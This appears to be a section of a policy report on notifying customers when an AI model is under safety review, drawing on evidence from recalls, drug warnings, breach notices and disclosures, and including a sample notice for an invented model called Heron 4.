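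Less experienced programmers, by contrast, did better without ChatGPT. In the first two working days of the block, they were about 10% more likely to record any output, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The effect then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT may have been giving beginners faulty code that took time to repair, but they can't rule out that it was just a distraction.

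The best evidence suggests that a sudden loss of access disrupts the average programmer very little in the first week. This is evidence against the assumption that every user needs warning of a possible withdrawal. Someone who uses a chat app for occasional help may have nothing worth preparing for.

The result probably doesn't extend to businesses that build on a model. GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard still worked during the block, and many people could reach ChatGPT through a VPN. ChatGPT was only four months old, so few companies could have built much on it. A programmer can switch to another chatbot in a minute, but a scheduling tool that sends patients' messages to an unavailable model will fail until an engineer changes it.

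The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 is a closer comparison, but the evidence is anecdotal. For example, one reviewer's coding workflow stalled, and Notion quickly switched its agents to Opus 4.8. No study like Kreitmeir and Raschky's seems to have estimated the suspension's effect on users' work.

### Who already has a second model

Notion could move its agents quickly because it had another model to move them to. Many large companies seem to have alternatives too. a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, reported in *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race* that 81% of the large companies it surveyed were using three or more model families in testing or production, up from 68% in an earlier survey.

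A company could use three model families and still have no tested replacement for any of them. According to a16z, companies spread their work across suppliers because the models are good at different things, with OpenAI strong in general chatbots and customer support and Anthropic in software development. If a company's coding model became unavailable, its customer support model might do the job badly or not at all. Equinix's *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2026), which cites the June suspension, advises companies to plan for a substitute that loses as little capability and performance as possible. The advice is sound, though Equinix has an interest in it because it sells data-centre services.

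Having a second supplier can still change the calculation a lot. Suppose the invented business already has a contract with another developer and its engineers have connected the software, so it needs only $3,000 of testing to be ready. Preparing then pays if the chance of withdrawal exceeds 1%. Even the 2% notice, which was worthless before, gains the business $3,000 on average.

A business that has already tested a substitute gains almost nothing from a notice about withdrawal, and one that would have to start from scratch should act only on the rare, serious notices. Frequent notices therefore help half-prepared customers most, a group that may include much of a16z's 81%. A developer could reasonably send those companies more notices than it sends to a five-person firm with one supplier, and notify the small firm only about the reviews most likely to end in a withdrawal.

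## Whether people who receive safety notices act on them

Many people ignore safety notices, and how many do so depends largely on what the notice asks of them. The calculations for the invented business left this out by assuming that a company acts on every notice worth acting on. The best evidence comes from recalls, drug warnings and letters about stolen data. Most of these are finding notices, so the evidence probably overstates how often people would act on a review notice, which asks them to go to some trouble over a fault that may not exist.

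### Notices that ask owners to return or repair something

American carmakers must write to the registered owners of recalled vehicles and offer a free repair. NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) covers 3,297 recalls of cars and light trucks from 2010 to 2022, involving about 336 million vehicles. By the fifth quarterly report after repairs became available, the main manufacturers had fixed about 61% of their recalled vehicles.

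The completion rate is much lower for older vehicles. In recalls from 2018 to 2022, it was 84.1% where the oldest vehicle was up to three years old, 62.6% where it was four to nine, and 34.2% where it was ten or more. NHTSA classifies each recall by its oldest vehicle because manufacturers don't report separate figures for each model year. Owners of newer cars still visit the dealer for servicing, and the dealer usually has their contact details. An older car may have changed hands several times. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) reports that up to 30% of the unrepaired vehicles in older recalls change owner or address each year. One manufacturer found that about 45% of owners with outstanding recalls might not have been receiving its notices.

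The clinic with the scheduling tool is rather like the third owner of a car, because the developer probably has no address for it.

People respond far less often to recalls of ordinary consumer goods. At a July 2017 workshop, CPSC presented figures on 865 closed recall cases from fiscal years 2013 to 2016 (*Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts*, 2018). Companies had corrected about 65% of the products involved, but that includes stock still in factories, warehouses and shops. Among products consumers had already bought, the figure was about 6%, ranging from 4% for products under $20 to about 32% for those costing $10,000 or more. The OECD's *Product recalls* reports response rates as low as 3% in some places.

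The 6% understates how many people acted on a recall. A parent who hears about a recall and throws away a $12 toy counts as having ignored it. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), an audit for Congress, also raises this problem. Charles Samuels, a lawyer from Mintz, told the workshop that CPSC was using the wrong measure and should count only products still in use. CPSC tried something like this in a report on 32 recalls and found that, on average, about 25% of the consumers believed to be using the products contacted the company. The two figures could easily be compatible. If only a quarter of the units sold were still in use, a 25% response among users would be about 6% of units sold.

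Other errors overstate the response to recalls. When a company offered a repair kit, CPSC knew how many people had asked for one but not how many had installed it. Nancy Cowles, of the child safety group Kids in Danger, pointed out that the 865 cases were all closed, and that recalls with a poor response were more likely to still be open.

Europeans report responding much more often. The European Commission's *Behavioural study on strategies to improve the effectiveness of product recalls* (2021) surveyed 10,013 people in ten countries. Of the 1,147 who described how they had responded to a recall, 50% had contacted the company, 13% had thrown the product away, 24% had kept using it with extra care, and 13% had done nothing. The share who contacted the company ranged from 34% in Bulgaria to 70% in Ireland.

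These studies count different things, which explains much of the gap between them:

| Evidence | Group counted | What they did | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPSC, 865 cases | Products that consumers had bought | Obtained a refund, replacement or repair | About 6% |
| CPSC, 32 recalls | People believed to be using the product | Contacted the company | About 25% |
| NHTSA, 3,297 recalls | Recalled vehicles, less those scrapped, stolen or exported | Had the vehicle repaired | About 61% |
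| European Commission, 1,147 people | People who remembered a recall that affected them | Contacted the company or threw the product away | 63% |

Cars are a special case because they are expensive and registered. In the other three rows, the share rises as the group narrows from everyone who bought the product to people who remember the recall. This suggests that many owners never hear about a recall, and that most who do take some action. But people also forget the notices they ignore. In interviews about the recall of Takata airbags, which could explode and throw metal fragments into the car, owners who had received several letters without acting often couldn't remember any of them.

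The Commission's researchers also asked 153 people why they had done nothing. A quarter said the product was cheap, 21% said the process took too much time or effort, and 20% saw no risk in continuing to use the product. Effort should matter less for a hosted model, because users don't have to return it and the developer can replace it for everyone overnight. But during a review the developer has no replacement yet, so the notice has to ask people to use the product differently.

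### Notices that ask doctors to change what they do

In 2012 Stacie Dusetzina and colleagues published a systematic review of 49 studies on how people responded to the FDA's drug warnings. Some warnings had fast, large effects, but many had delayed effects or none. When the FDA advised monitoring patients on a drug more closely, doctors tended to prescribe it less, while monitoring increased only modestly and briefly. *End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents*, a later study of anaemia drugs given to cancer patients, cites this finding and adds that even boxed warnings, the FDA's most prominent kind, have had mixed results in reducing use.

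The result on monitoring is a bad sign for the clinic's precaution. Having a receptionist read every message that mentions a symptom is a form of monitoring, and it has to continue until the review ends. If receptionists behave like the doctors in those studies, some clinics will switch the tool off, and others will check messages carefully for a week or two and then stop.

Warnings seem to work better if they specify what doctors should do. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* compares warnings from 2004 and 2009 about giving antipsychotic drugs to older people with dementia. It tested whether prescribing trends in Scotland between 2001 and 2011 changed after each warning. Prescribing fell after both, but the evidence of an effect was much stronger for the 2004 warning. The warnings differed markedly in design and in how doctors received them. Earlier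 research on FDA warnings had also found larger effects when they clearly stated the action expected. Two warnings are too few to show which difference between them mattered.

#### The response to an early notice

All of these warnings followed some kind of conclusion. The FDA's early communications about varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, are closer to a review notice because the agency issued them before it changed the drug's label. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration* examines what happened next in the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which provides health care to US military veterans. The VHA added its own safety measures, and its doctors prescribed less varenicline. Use also fell by 38% in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

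People can respond strongly to a notice about an unresolved concern. But the study could not separate the effect of the FDA's early communications from the effects of its later label change, the VHA's own messages and prescribing guidance, or national trends. The early notices alone could account for anywhere from very little to most of the decline. The decline also may not have been good for patients, since smoking is dangerous too.

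The VHA, a large organisation with pharmacists and managers, received an early warning, decided what it meant for its own patients, and gave its doctors guidance. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to notify businesses that depend on an AI system, because a software company could do the same for the clinics it serves.

None of these studies isolates the effect of the black triangle that European regulators put on some medicines. This effect would be hard to measure because a new medicine often carries the triangle from its first day on sale, so there is no earlier period to compare.

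#### How studies can exaggerate the effect

A decline in use after a safety notice may not be caused by the notice. In May 2007, a medical journal published an analysis that linked the diabetes drug rosiglitazone to heart attacks. Dispensing in Canada had fallen substantially by October, before the Canadian government issued its notice in November, and use continued to fall until the end of 2010. Comparing the years before and after November would attribute to the notice a decline that had already begun. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* concludes that the data can't show whether the notice added to the decline.

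*Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England*, a study of a letter to doctors about the bladder drug mirabegron, points out that much of the research on drug warnings may overstate their effect because it compares use before and after a warning without allowing for existing trends. Studies with stronger designs tend to find smaller or mixed effects, as this one did.

### Notices that offer help after a data breach

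Companies that lose customers' data usually have to tell them, and often offer free credit monitoring, which alerts people if someone borrows money in their name. Ablon, Heaton and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of American adults for *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* (2016). About 26% remembered receiving a breach notice in the previous year, and half of those had received at least two. Of all respondents who had ever received a notice, 44% already knew about the breach, typically from the news media or a third party.

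When companies offered free monitoring, 62% of people accepted. Their decisions depended on the time and effort required, their trust in the company and the monitoring service, and whether they already had similar protection. Only 11% stopped dealing with the company that had lost their data. That might reassure an AI developer, although chatbot users can often leave more easily than bank customers.

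The 62% figure is probably too high an estimate for everyone who was notified, because Ablon and colleagues relied on what people remembered. It still compares well with response rates for most recalls, though the request was easy because somebody else did the monitoring and it was free.

People did much less when they had to organise their own protection. In September 2017 the credit-reporting company Equifax disclosed a breach that affected nearly half the US population. Yixin Zou and colleagues interviewed 24 consumers about it. Many knew about the breach and were worried, but few had found out whether it affected them, and fewer still had done anything to protect themselves. The effort and expense put some people off. Others thought they were unlikely to be victims or planned to wait until something went wrong. The sample is small, but the interviews suggest that worrying people more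 wouldn't have been enough.

### Warnings about AI

None of these studies concerns AI, and people may treat a chatbot differently from a car because they use it many times a day and a warning can appear beside the answer it concerns. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested a similar kind of warning. They asked 404 people, some of whom had help from an invented AI search engine, to answer medical questions. When the AI's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. A more impersonal phrase, "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

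People can evidently adjust to a warning if they see it while deciding whether to trust an answer. This suggests that during the weekend of the GPT-4o fault, a warning above personal advice could have helped ChatGPT's users more than a post on OpenAI's website. It doesn't show that people would remember an email about a safety review three days after receiving it.

Usage figures after a publicised incident would be harder to learn from. If a chatbot is gaining users quickly, total use may keep rising even if a notice drives some people away. As with rosiglitazone, users may have read about the fault before the developer wrote to them. Total use also doesn't measure whether those who stayed were more careful.

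A developer could get better evidence from its own notices by sending two versions, each to a random half of the affected customers, and counting how many in each group take the recommended precaution. Every customer would still receive a warning. To reliably distinguish a 25% response from a 20% one, the developer would need about 1,100 customers in each group (at the usual 5% significance level with 80% power). Many developers have enough business customers to run this comparison the first time they send a notice.

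### What raises the response

Most of the practical advice on notices comes from the Takata recall, the largest in automotive history. Carmakers and state governments tried many ways to reach owners, and an independent monitor collected the results, which NHTSA summarises. Most of these efforts were pilots, and NHTSA acknowledges there is no body of peer-reviewed research on how recall messages change behaviour. But several of the results agree with evidence from other fields.

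#### Direct contact

CPSC found a consumer response of about 50% when companies could contact all or nearly all buyers directly, and 6% when they relied on a press release. Direct contact can't account for the whole difference, because companies that know their customers often sell different products from companies that don't. For example, two of the recalls with very high response rates involved emergency transmitters, which people wear to call for help, and owners have an obvious reason to want one that works.

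The European study gives better evidence that direct contact itself helps. Participants imagined that they owned products such as a coffee machine, and the researchers varied whether they learned of a recall by email or from an advertisement on a website. The email significantly increased the response. Participants faced no real danger, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real recalls, but the direction agrees with CPSC's figures. *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) lists better direct notice as the first priority for CPSC's further work with companies.

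Whether people act on a notice also depends on who sends it. In 2019 several state motor vehicle departments put their own logos on letters to about 4.6 million owners of cars with Takata airbags. Across such campaigns, repair rates were two to three times those from the manufacturers' letters alone. Virginia's road toll service emailed about 37,000 account holders and got completion rates eight to ten times higher than other methods. These senders had current contact details, and owners trusted them more than a dealer who might want to sell them a car. A clinic might pay more attention to the company that supplies its scheduling tool than to a developer it has never dealt with.

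#### A clear action and a clear danger

Many Takata owners had misunderstood their letters, thinking that the airbag might fail to inflate or that a seat belt would keep them safe. Messages with words such as "kill" and "explode" got more people to act than messages that called the part "defective". In the European study's focus groups, "overheating" seemed mild to several people, while "electric shock" made them want to stop using the product at once. One Portuguese participant said of the overheating message, "I'd probably make one or two coffees more before returning it."

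Small obstacles also affect whether people respond. One carmaker simplified the menu on its telephone line and received six times as many calls. In a 2018 survey, 40% of vehicle owners gave inconvenience as the main reason for not responding to a recall.

#### A remedy

People are less likely to act on a recall notice when they can't yet get a repair. The recall completion rate was roughly 67% when manufacturers told owners that a repair was available within 60 days of reporting the defect, and roughly 45% when they took a year to do so. The 2025 NHTSA report suggests that owners who try to get a repair and can't may become frustrated or lose interest.

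This is a serious problem for review notices because the developer doesn't yet know what to repair. The closest substitute for a repair is a precaution that takes effect immediately and needs no further effort. The developer of the clinic's model could build a setting that sends every message about a symptom to a person. The clinic would still have to read those messages, but nobody would have to remember to look for them. If the danger were serious enough, the developer could turn the setting on for every medical customer and let customers turn it off.

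Australia temporarily refused to register cars with unrepaired Takata airbags, and manufacturers eventually completed 99.9% of the recall. Turning on a precaution by default in an AI system would similarly protect people who never read the notice, but it would also interrupt the work of customers whose tools had no fault.

#### Repetition

Owners of cars with recalled Takata airbags responded better to a series of messages through several channels than to one letter. Two-thirds of those surveyed wanted several notifications a month. Some new cars show a recall message when the driver starts the engine and repeat it every seven days unless someone dismisses it. Later notices can also reach owners who haven't had the repair done. California, Texas, Maryland and Ohio used federal grants to tell people about outstanding recalls when they renewed a vehicle's registration. The states sent notices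 about 9.5 million recalls, and owners had the repairs done for nearly 2 million of them, or about 21%. Some of those owners would have had the repair done anyway.

All of these messages concerned one known fault, so this evidence supports sending repeated reminders about a single serious review more than it supports notifying people about every review, including minor ones.

### What Article 36 requires

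The European Union has written some of these lessons into law. Article 36 of its General Product Safety Regulation, which EdLaw's *Recalls, remedies and penalties* reproduces from EUR-Lex, sets out what a written recall notice to consumers has to contain. The regulation has applied since 13 December 2024. A notice must be easy to understand, be in the language of each country where the product was available, and include:

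- a headline consisting of the words "Product safety recall"
- a description of the product, with a picture, its name and brand, any identification numbers, and where and when shops sold it, if known
- a clear description of the hazard
- what consumers should do, including an instruction to stop using the product immediately
- the remedies on offer
- a free phone number or interactive online service
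- encouragement to tell other people about the recall, if appropriate

The article also bans language that makes the danger seem smaller, including "voluntary", "precautionary", "discretionary", "in rare situations" and "in specific situations", as well as any statement that no accidents have been reported. Companies had used softening terms in 35 of the 55 recall campaigns that the European Commission study examined. In 27, the company called its action voluntary or precautionary, and in 20 it said that the fault occurred only in rare cases or specific conditions. Some focus group participants weren't sure what "voluntary" meant, or whether it referred to them or to the company.

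The preceding article requires companies to directly contact the affected customers they can identify. The following article normally gives consumers a choice of at least two remedies from repair, replacement and refund. CPSC's figures support the rule on remedies, since consumers responded well when companies offered several options.

Article 36 applies to recalls, which follow a decision that a product is dangerous, so a developer can't copy it unchanged for a review notice. It would be false to tell clinics that the model is dangerous when nobody has established that. A review notice is also precautionary by definition, and it has to make clear to readers that the danger is uncertain.

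The notice needs only one plain sentence about the developer's doubt, such as "We have not confirmed the fault." The rest can describe the harm the fault would cause, if it exists, as concretely as a recall notice would. A sentence like "In rare situations, bookings may be suboptimal" plays down that harm. It may also be wrong, because the developer doesn't yet know how rare the fault is.

The ban on mentioning the absence of accidents needs more adjustment for safety reviews. Once a company knows that a product is dangerous, saying that nobody has been hurt yet mostly distracts readers. During a review, though, the number of reports helps them judge whether the fault is real. It seems better to give that number than to say that nobody has come to harm, since the developer may not know what happened to the patients.

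### A sample review notice

Suppose the clinic's tool runs on an invented model called Heron 4. The developer could send this to every business that uses the model for medical messages:

> Heron 4 is under safety review because it may delay urgent medical care. It may treat a message about chest pain as routine, so a patient having a heart attack could wait days for an appointment. We have had three reports and are testing the model now, but we have not confirmed the fault. **We ask you to turn on "Send symptoms to staff" in your settings today.** It is free and takes a minute, and you can keep using Heron 4 for other messages. You are receiving this because your account used Heron 4 in the past 30 days. If you supply clinics, we ask you to forward it to them today. We will write again by 30 April, whatever we find. You can call our free line for help at any hour.

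The headline includes the model's name and the harm, because many people will read nothing else. Its wording is "Safety review", where Article 36 would require "Product safety recall". The notice describes the danger first, then the doubt about it, then the instruction, so a reader who stops at the instruction has already seen the danger and the doubt.

The notice contains one main request for clinics and no instruction to stop using the model. The European Commission's *Recall template* permits a similar exception for a product that people can use safely for a time under conditions specified in the recall notice. A clinic told to abandon the whole tool might wait for proof before acting.

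I would leave the word "kill" out of the Heron 4 notice, although it worked in the Takata recall. Investigators knew that Takata's airbags could kill people, and nobody yet knows whether Heron 4 can. A stronger word might persuade more clinics to turn on the setting, but it might also persuade some to switch off a tool that works.

The software company's engineers need details that would confuse a receptionist, such as the affected snapshot, examples of the three messages and the tests under way. The developer could put these on a linked page. It should also show the notice in the account settings, next to the switch, and repeat it every week to accounts that have not turned the switch on. Customers who have turned it on would then get only the result.

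The switch would also solve CPSC's measurement problem. The developer would know exactly how many customers had received the notice and how many had turned on the setting, so it could calculate the response rate, which is the share of notified customers who did what the notice asked. It would not know how many had protected themselves in another way, such as by moving to another model. A second button, "We have dealt with this another way", would let the developer count most of them.

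### Who would probably respond

Businesses that depend on the system are the most likely to act on a notice. The developer or platform can contact them directly, they have staff who can change a setting, and they are accountable to their own customers. The closest precedent is the VHA's response to the varenicline notices, although the VHA is far larger than a five-person software company.

Clinics would probably respond to a safety notice if the software company told them what to do, but not if they had to find the notice themselves. In NHTSA's 2019 research, only 18% of those surveyed had ever used its website to check for recalls. The study of company filings found that investors also failed to read changes in public documents.

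Developers can easily reach chat app users with an on-screen message, but giving them something definite to do is harder. Users would have to stay constantly vigilant to follow a notice like "Be careful with medical advice," and even doctors stayed vigilant only briefly. Users are more likely to act on a warning beside a relevant answer, or on a button that sends their question to a different model.

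People with no account, such as the clinic's patients or someone whose photograph a stranger has uploaded to Grok, are the least likely to respond. If their response rate were similar to the 6% that CPSC reports for press releases, few of them would act on a public announcement.

A rough calculation shows how much the method of notice could matter. Suppose 100 software companies each supply 10 clinics. If 6% of the clinics acted on a public announcement, 60 of the 1,000 would be protected. If the developer instead wrote to the software companies and half of them changed their tools, 500 would be protected. If that half only forwarded the message, and half of their clinics acted on it, the number would be 250. The 6% and 50% come from recalls of ordinary consumer goods, so the real rates could be quite different. But the share of companies that changed their tools would have to fall to 6%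 before writing to them protected as few clinics as the public announcement.

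## What harm early notices do

Some people who act on a safety notice end up worse off, as they may give up something that was helping them. A notice can also hurt a company whose product turns out to be fine, or help attackers find weaknesses. Researchers have measured all three kinds of harm outside AI, though mostly for notices issued after some finding.

### Giving up something that helps

#### The contraceptive pill in 1995

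In October 1995 the UK's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that "third-generation" contraceptive pills, which contained gestodene or desogestrel, carried about twice the risk of blood clots in the veins as older pills. The Independent reported that the warning covered seven brands and 1.5 million women. Officials advised women to keep taking the pill until the end of their cycle and then talk to a doctor.

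Many women stopped taking the pill immediately after the alert. BPAS, a charity that carried out 18% of abortions in England and Wales, put the share at 41%, but that figure presumably covers only women who came to it for help. A study published by the Office for National Statistics, reported by Laurance (1997) in *Health*, suggested that one in twenty of all pill users may have stopped. The study estimated that the alert led to 30,000 more conceptions than expected and 10,000 more abortions.

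Most women seem to have changed pills instead. Use of third-generation pills fell by nearly 60%, but the total volume of pill prescribing stayed the same, according to The Pharma Letter's *Sharp fall in pill spend after UK scare*. So a small minority of users probably accounted for most of the harm.

In *Health information and health outcomes*, Del Bono, Francesconi and Best (2011) tested whether the warning caused the rise. They compared the months before and after October 1995 with the same months in other years to remove the usual seasonal changes. Over the five months after the warning, conceptions were about 7% higher than expected, abortions about 9% higher and births 6% to 7% higher. There was no such jump after October 1996 or October 1997, so coincidence is unlikely. The effect was strongest among younger women, with conceptions rising by 8% to 11% in the age groups under 30 but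 by a statistically insignificant 2.8% among women of 36 and over.

This is good evidence that the warning and the news coverage together caused extra pregnancies. It can't separate their effects, because Del Bono and colleagues did not know which women had heard the warning, or how. They also did not count the clots that women avoided by changing pills, so the study can't show whether the warning did more harm than good. Ann Furedi, director of the Birth Control Trust, pointed out at the time that pregnancy carried twice the clot risk of the suspect pills. A woman who stopped taking them and became pregnant had therefore increased her risk of a clot.

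The warning was probably right, and waiting for more proof would not have prevented the harm. Del Bono and colleagues write that later evidence disproved the original studies, but other researchers disagree. *Estimate of Venous Thromboembolism and Related-Deaths*, a study of pill users in France, cites research since 1995 that found a higher risk with third-generation pills. *A Tale as Old as Time* (2026) describes a count from the end of 1998, in which three major studies without industry sponsorship had found the higher risk and three sponsored ones had not.

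Telling doctors first might have prevented some of this harm. Mansour and Szarewski's *Social consequences. The 'pill scare'* (1999) reports that the committee issued its warning before the research papers came out, and that many doctors received their official letter only after the media had reported the news. Patients overwhelmed surgeries with calls about an announcement that staff had often not seen. In The Independent's *Anatomy of a Pill scare*, the Chief Medical Officer defended the decision, writing that the overriding concern was the safety of the women taking the pills. That concern is a good reason to warn patients, but it doesn't explain why doctors weren't told before the media.

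#### Antidepressants for young people

The FDA's warnings about antidepressants began with something close to a review notice. In October 2003 the agency announced that preliminary data suggested more suicidal thoughts and behaviour among young people taking the drugs than among those on a placebo. It then had outside experts reclassify the reports from 23 trials without knowing which patients had taken the drug. The odds of suicidal thoughts or behaviour were 1.71 times as high on antidepressants as on a placebo (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 2.77), although nobody in the trials died by suicide. In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning, and in 2007 it extended the warning to young adults.

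Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior*, examined what happened after the warnings in 11 American health plans. They projected the earlier trends forward and compared them with the actual figures for the second year after the warnings. They used hospital and emergency treatment for poisoning by psychotropic drugs, which are mostly tranquillisers, as a stand-in for suicide attempts.

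| Age | Change in antidepressant use | Change in poisonings (95% confidence interval) | Change in suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–17 | −31.0% | +21.7% (4.9% to 38.5%) | None found |
| 18–29 | −24.3% | +33.7% (26.9% to 40.4%) | None found |
| 30–64 | −14.5% | +5.2% (−6.5% to 16.9%) | None found |

The increases come to about 77 extra poisonings in a year among 2.5 million young people. Use also fell among adults over 30, whom the FDA had never warned.

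Because Lu and colleagues allowed for existing trends, a slow change already under way can't explain the results. But the data cover whole populations, so they don't show whether the people who went without treatment were the ones who took overdoses. The results for girls aged 10 to 17 don't fit well with the idea that lost treatment led to overdoses. Their antidepressant use fell by about 35%, yet their poisonings hardly changed, and the significant increase in that age group was among boys. Lu and colleagues also left out the five quarters from late 2003 to the end of 2004, when the FDA was issuing its advisories, so the study can't separate the effect of the early notices from that of the boxed warning.

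The main published criticism concerns the use of poisonings to measure suicide attempts. Barber, Miller and Azrael, two of whom had helped validate that measure, replied that it detects only about 40% of attempts and that a third of the poisonings in the validation study were not attempts. *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) reports this reply and adds that Lu and colleagues cited the measure's accuracy in Canada, where 79.7% of poisonings were attempts, although the American figure was lower (67.2%).

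A measure that misses most suicide attempts can still detect an increase if it misses the same share every year. The lack of any rise in attempts or suicides in five other data sources listed by Barber and colleagues is harder to explain. Spielmans and colleagues think the FDA was right to warn because its evidence came from randomised trials, unlike the evidence that the warning caused harm.

In a later review, *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024) argue firmly for the opposite view. They found 34 studies and kept the 11 whose designs met their standards for reducing bias. Several of these found that young people received less mental health care after the warnings, and the review also reports marked increases in poisonings and suicide deaths over that period. The FDA had wanted doctors to monitor young patients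 more closely, but only one of the 11 studies measured this, and it found no evidence that monitoring increased.

The review is not an independent check on the 2014 study, because Soumerai, Lu and Jeanne Madden worked on both. Choosing studies by their design also does not improve a disputed measure of suicide attempts. The evidence for an increase in suicide deaths must come from other studies, since Lu and colleagues found no such increase.

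I find the evidence that Americans cut back on treatment convincing, but the evidence that this led to more suicide attempts is much weaker. Even the drop in treatment may depend on the country. *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* compared use of the main type of antidepressant in Britain and the Netherlands from 2000 to 2010. After each period of warnings, use trended upwards in Britain and fell only a little in the Netherlands, though the researchers do not attribute either change to the coverage.

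#### Advice on what not to stop

Supporters of early notice can reply that a notice should tell people what to keep doing as well as what to change. Regulators have tried this, but neither of these cases tested it properly. In 1995 the official advice was to finish the course, and thousands of women ignored it. In 2007 the FDA revised its message to ask doctors and the public to consider the risk of leaving depression untreated. Antidepressant use did not fall abruptly again, and among adolescents it partly recovered after 2008. Lu and colleagues could not tell whether the new wording helped or the effect of the first warnings was fading.

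For the clinic, the equivalent of giving up the pill would be switching off the whole scheduling tool, which would leave patients with urgent symptoms waiting for a receptionist to answer the phone. If even a few clinics did this, the harm could cancel out the benefit to all the others. Suppose a developer notifies 1,000 clinics of a fault that has a 20% chance of being real and, if real, would delay two urgent cases at each clinic before the review ends. After the notice, 250 clinics take the recommended precaution and 50 switch the tool off, which delays three urgent cases at each of those 50.

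- The precaution prevents 250 × 0.2 × 2 = 100 delays on average.
- Switching the tool off prevents 50 × 0.2 × 2 = 20 delays, but causes 50 × 3 = 150.

The notice therefore causes 30 more delays than it prevents, even though five times as many clinics followed it as overreacted. If clearer wording persuaded half of the 50 clinics that overreacted to leave the tool on, the notice would prevent 35 more delays than it caused, even if those clinics didn't take the precaution.

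The sample notice for Heron 4 tells clinics that they can keep using the model for other messages. A developer could test the effect of that sentence by leaving it out of half the notices and counting how many clinics in each group switch the tool off.

### Punishing a company that is later cleared

The best evidence of harm to companies comes from securities law. Investors usually hear about an SEC investigation only if the company discloses it or the agency takes action. In *Is “Not Guilty” the Same as “Innocent”?*, Solomon and Soltes (2021) used confidential SEC records to identify companies that the agency had investigated for financial fraud but never charged. Some had voluntarily disclosed the investigation and others had not. Over the following year, the shares of those that disclosed did 11.7% worse than the others.

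According to Benefits Canada, the records covered all the fraud investigations that the SEC opened from 2002 to 2005. IR Impact's *IR papers* (2019) gives the number as around 600. Both sources describe an earlier version of the study, in which the gap grew from almost 7% after two months to 12.7% after a year, so investors did not quickly forgive the companies that had spoken up. The chief executives of those companies were also about 14 percentage points more likely to lose or leave their jobs by the end of the following year, and shareholders were more likely to sue.

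Comparing uncharged companies that disclosed an SEC investigation with those that stayed silent about one is much better than comparing them with companies the SEC never investigated. Soltes suggests that an investigation takes up managers' time. Both groups of uncharged companies were under investigation, so this distraction explains the gap between them only if the disclosed investigations were more demanding.

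The study shows that disclosure went with worse results, but it can't rule out that the companies that disclosed were in worse shape to begin with. Companies chose whether to disclose, and one with a serious problem, or one that expected a leak, had more reason to. The absence of charges also doesn't prove that a company did nothing wrong. Dan Goelzer, whose newsletter Dunshee (2019) quotes in *Voluntary Disclosures of SEC Investigations*, called the research "intriguing" but advised companies not to base a decision about disclosure on it, because their circumstances vary so widely.

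More prominent disclosures also seem to hurt companies more. Companies that announced an investigation in a press release did worse than those that mentioned it in a filing. Solomon thinks this is partly because investors overlook the less visible disclosures, and he also suspects a lasting stigma. The features that get a clinic to read a review notice, such as a plain headline and weekly reminders, could therefore also do the developer more harm.

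An AI developer might lose less than these companies did. A fraud investigation casts doubt on everything a company's managers say, while a safety review usually concerns one model, which customers can test. If every developer had to announce its reviews, opening one would also look less like an admission of fault. Solomon wants regulators either to require every company to disclose or to state clearly that they will not punish companies for not disclosing.

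It is unclear how much of this loss would be recovered if whoever opened a review closed it just as publicly, though that is the usual proposal and seems fair. Solomon and Soltes compared disclosure with silence, so their results don't show the effect of announcing an all-clear. When the FDA announced the end of its tiotropium review, it didn't report whether patients who had given up the inhaler went back to it. A developer could find out from its own records by counting how many of the customers who left after a review notice came back after the closing one.

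### Helping attackers

Attacks on a software flaw often increase sharply once the flaw is public. In a 2012 study of data from 11 million computers, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş found 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. After disclosure, attacks increased by up to 100,000 times, but the starting numbers were tiny because only a few attackers had known about the flaws. The flaws were also unusual, since attackers never use most published flaws.

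The same study contains an argument against secrecy. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, during which the victims did not know they had anything to defend against.

The reply to this harm is to withhold the details until there is a fix, as in coordinated disclosure. This reply has been tested better than the other two. Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham (2015) compared flaws that researchers disclosed in full immediately with flaws they first reported through limited channels. Full disclosure led to earlier attacks, which spread faster and reached more of the possible targets. The two groups of flaws may have differed in other ways, but the result supports some delay.

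Releasing a fix can also attract attackers. In an earlier study of attacks on decoy computers, Ashish Arora and colleagues found that attacks jumped when a software maker released a fix for a previously secret flaw. Customers of a hosted model mostly avoid this danger because they don't have to install fixes themselves.

All these studies measured what happened after someone published a specific flaw. A review notice can leave out the details, and nobody seems to have measured how many more attacks such a vague notice would cause. The Fable 5 case doesn't provide that evidence, because Anthropic switched the model off so soon after telling customers about the suspected jailbreak. Until there is better evidence, it seems reasonable to leave any technical clue out of a public notice about a security flaw.

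### Reactions to the Fable 5 suspension

The closest test of these harms in AI is the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. It is only indirect evidence about review notices, because it was a withdrawal. Customers lost the models whether or not they were worried, so they were reacting both to that loss and to the news that officials doubted the models' safety. Anthropic also kept all its other models running, which gave customers less reason to leave.

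#### Measured data

Early notices do very little harm. Anthropic listed its shares that November, five months after the suspension of Fable 5. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) describes a strong debut that made it one of the most valuable American companies, followed by a 6% fall in early trading the next morning. The suspension did not prevent the listing, but the share price can't show what it cost Anthropic, because we don't know what the price would have been if Fable 5 had kept running all summer.

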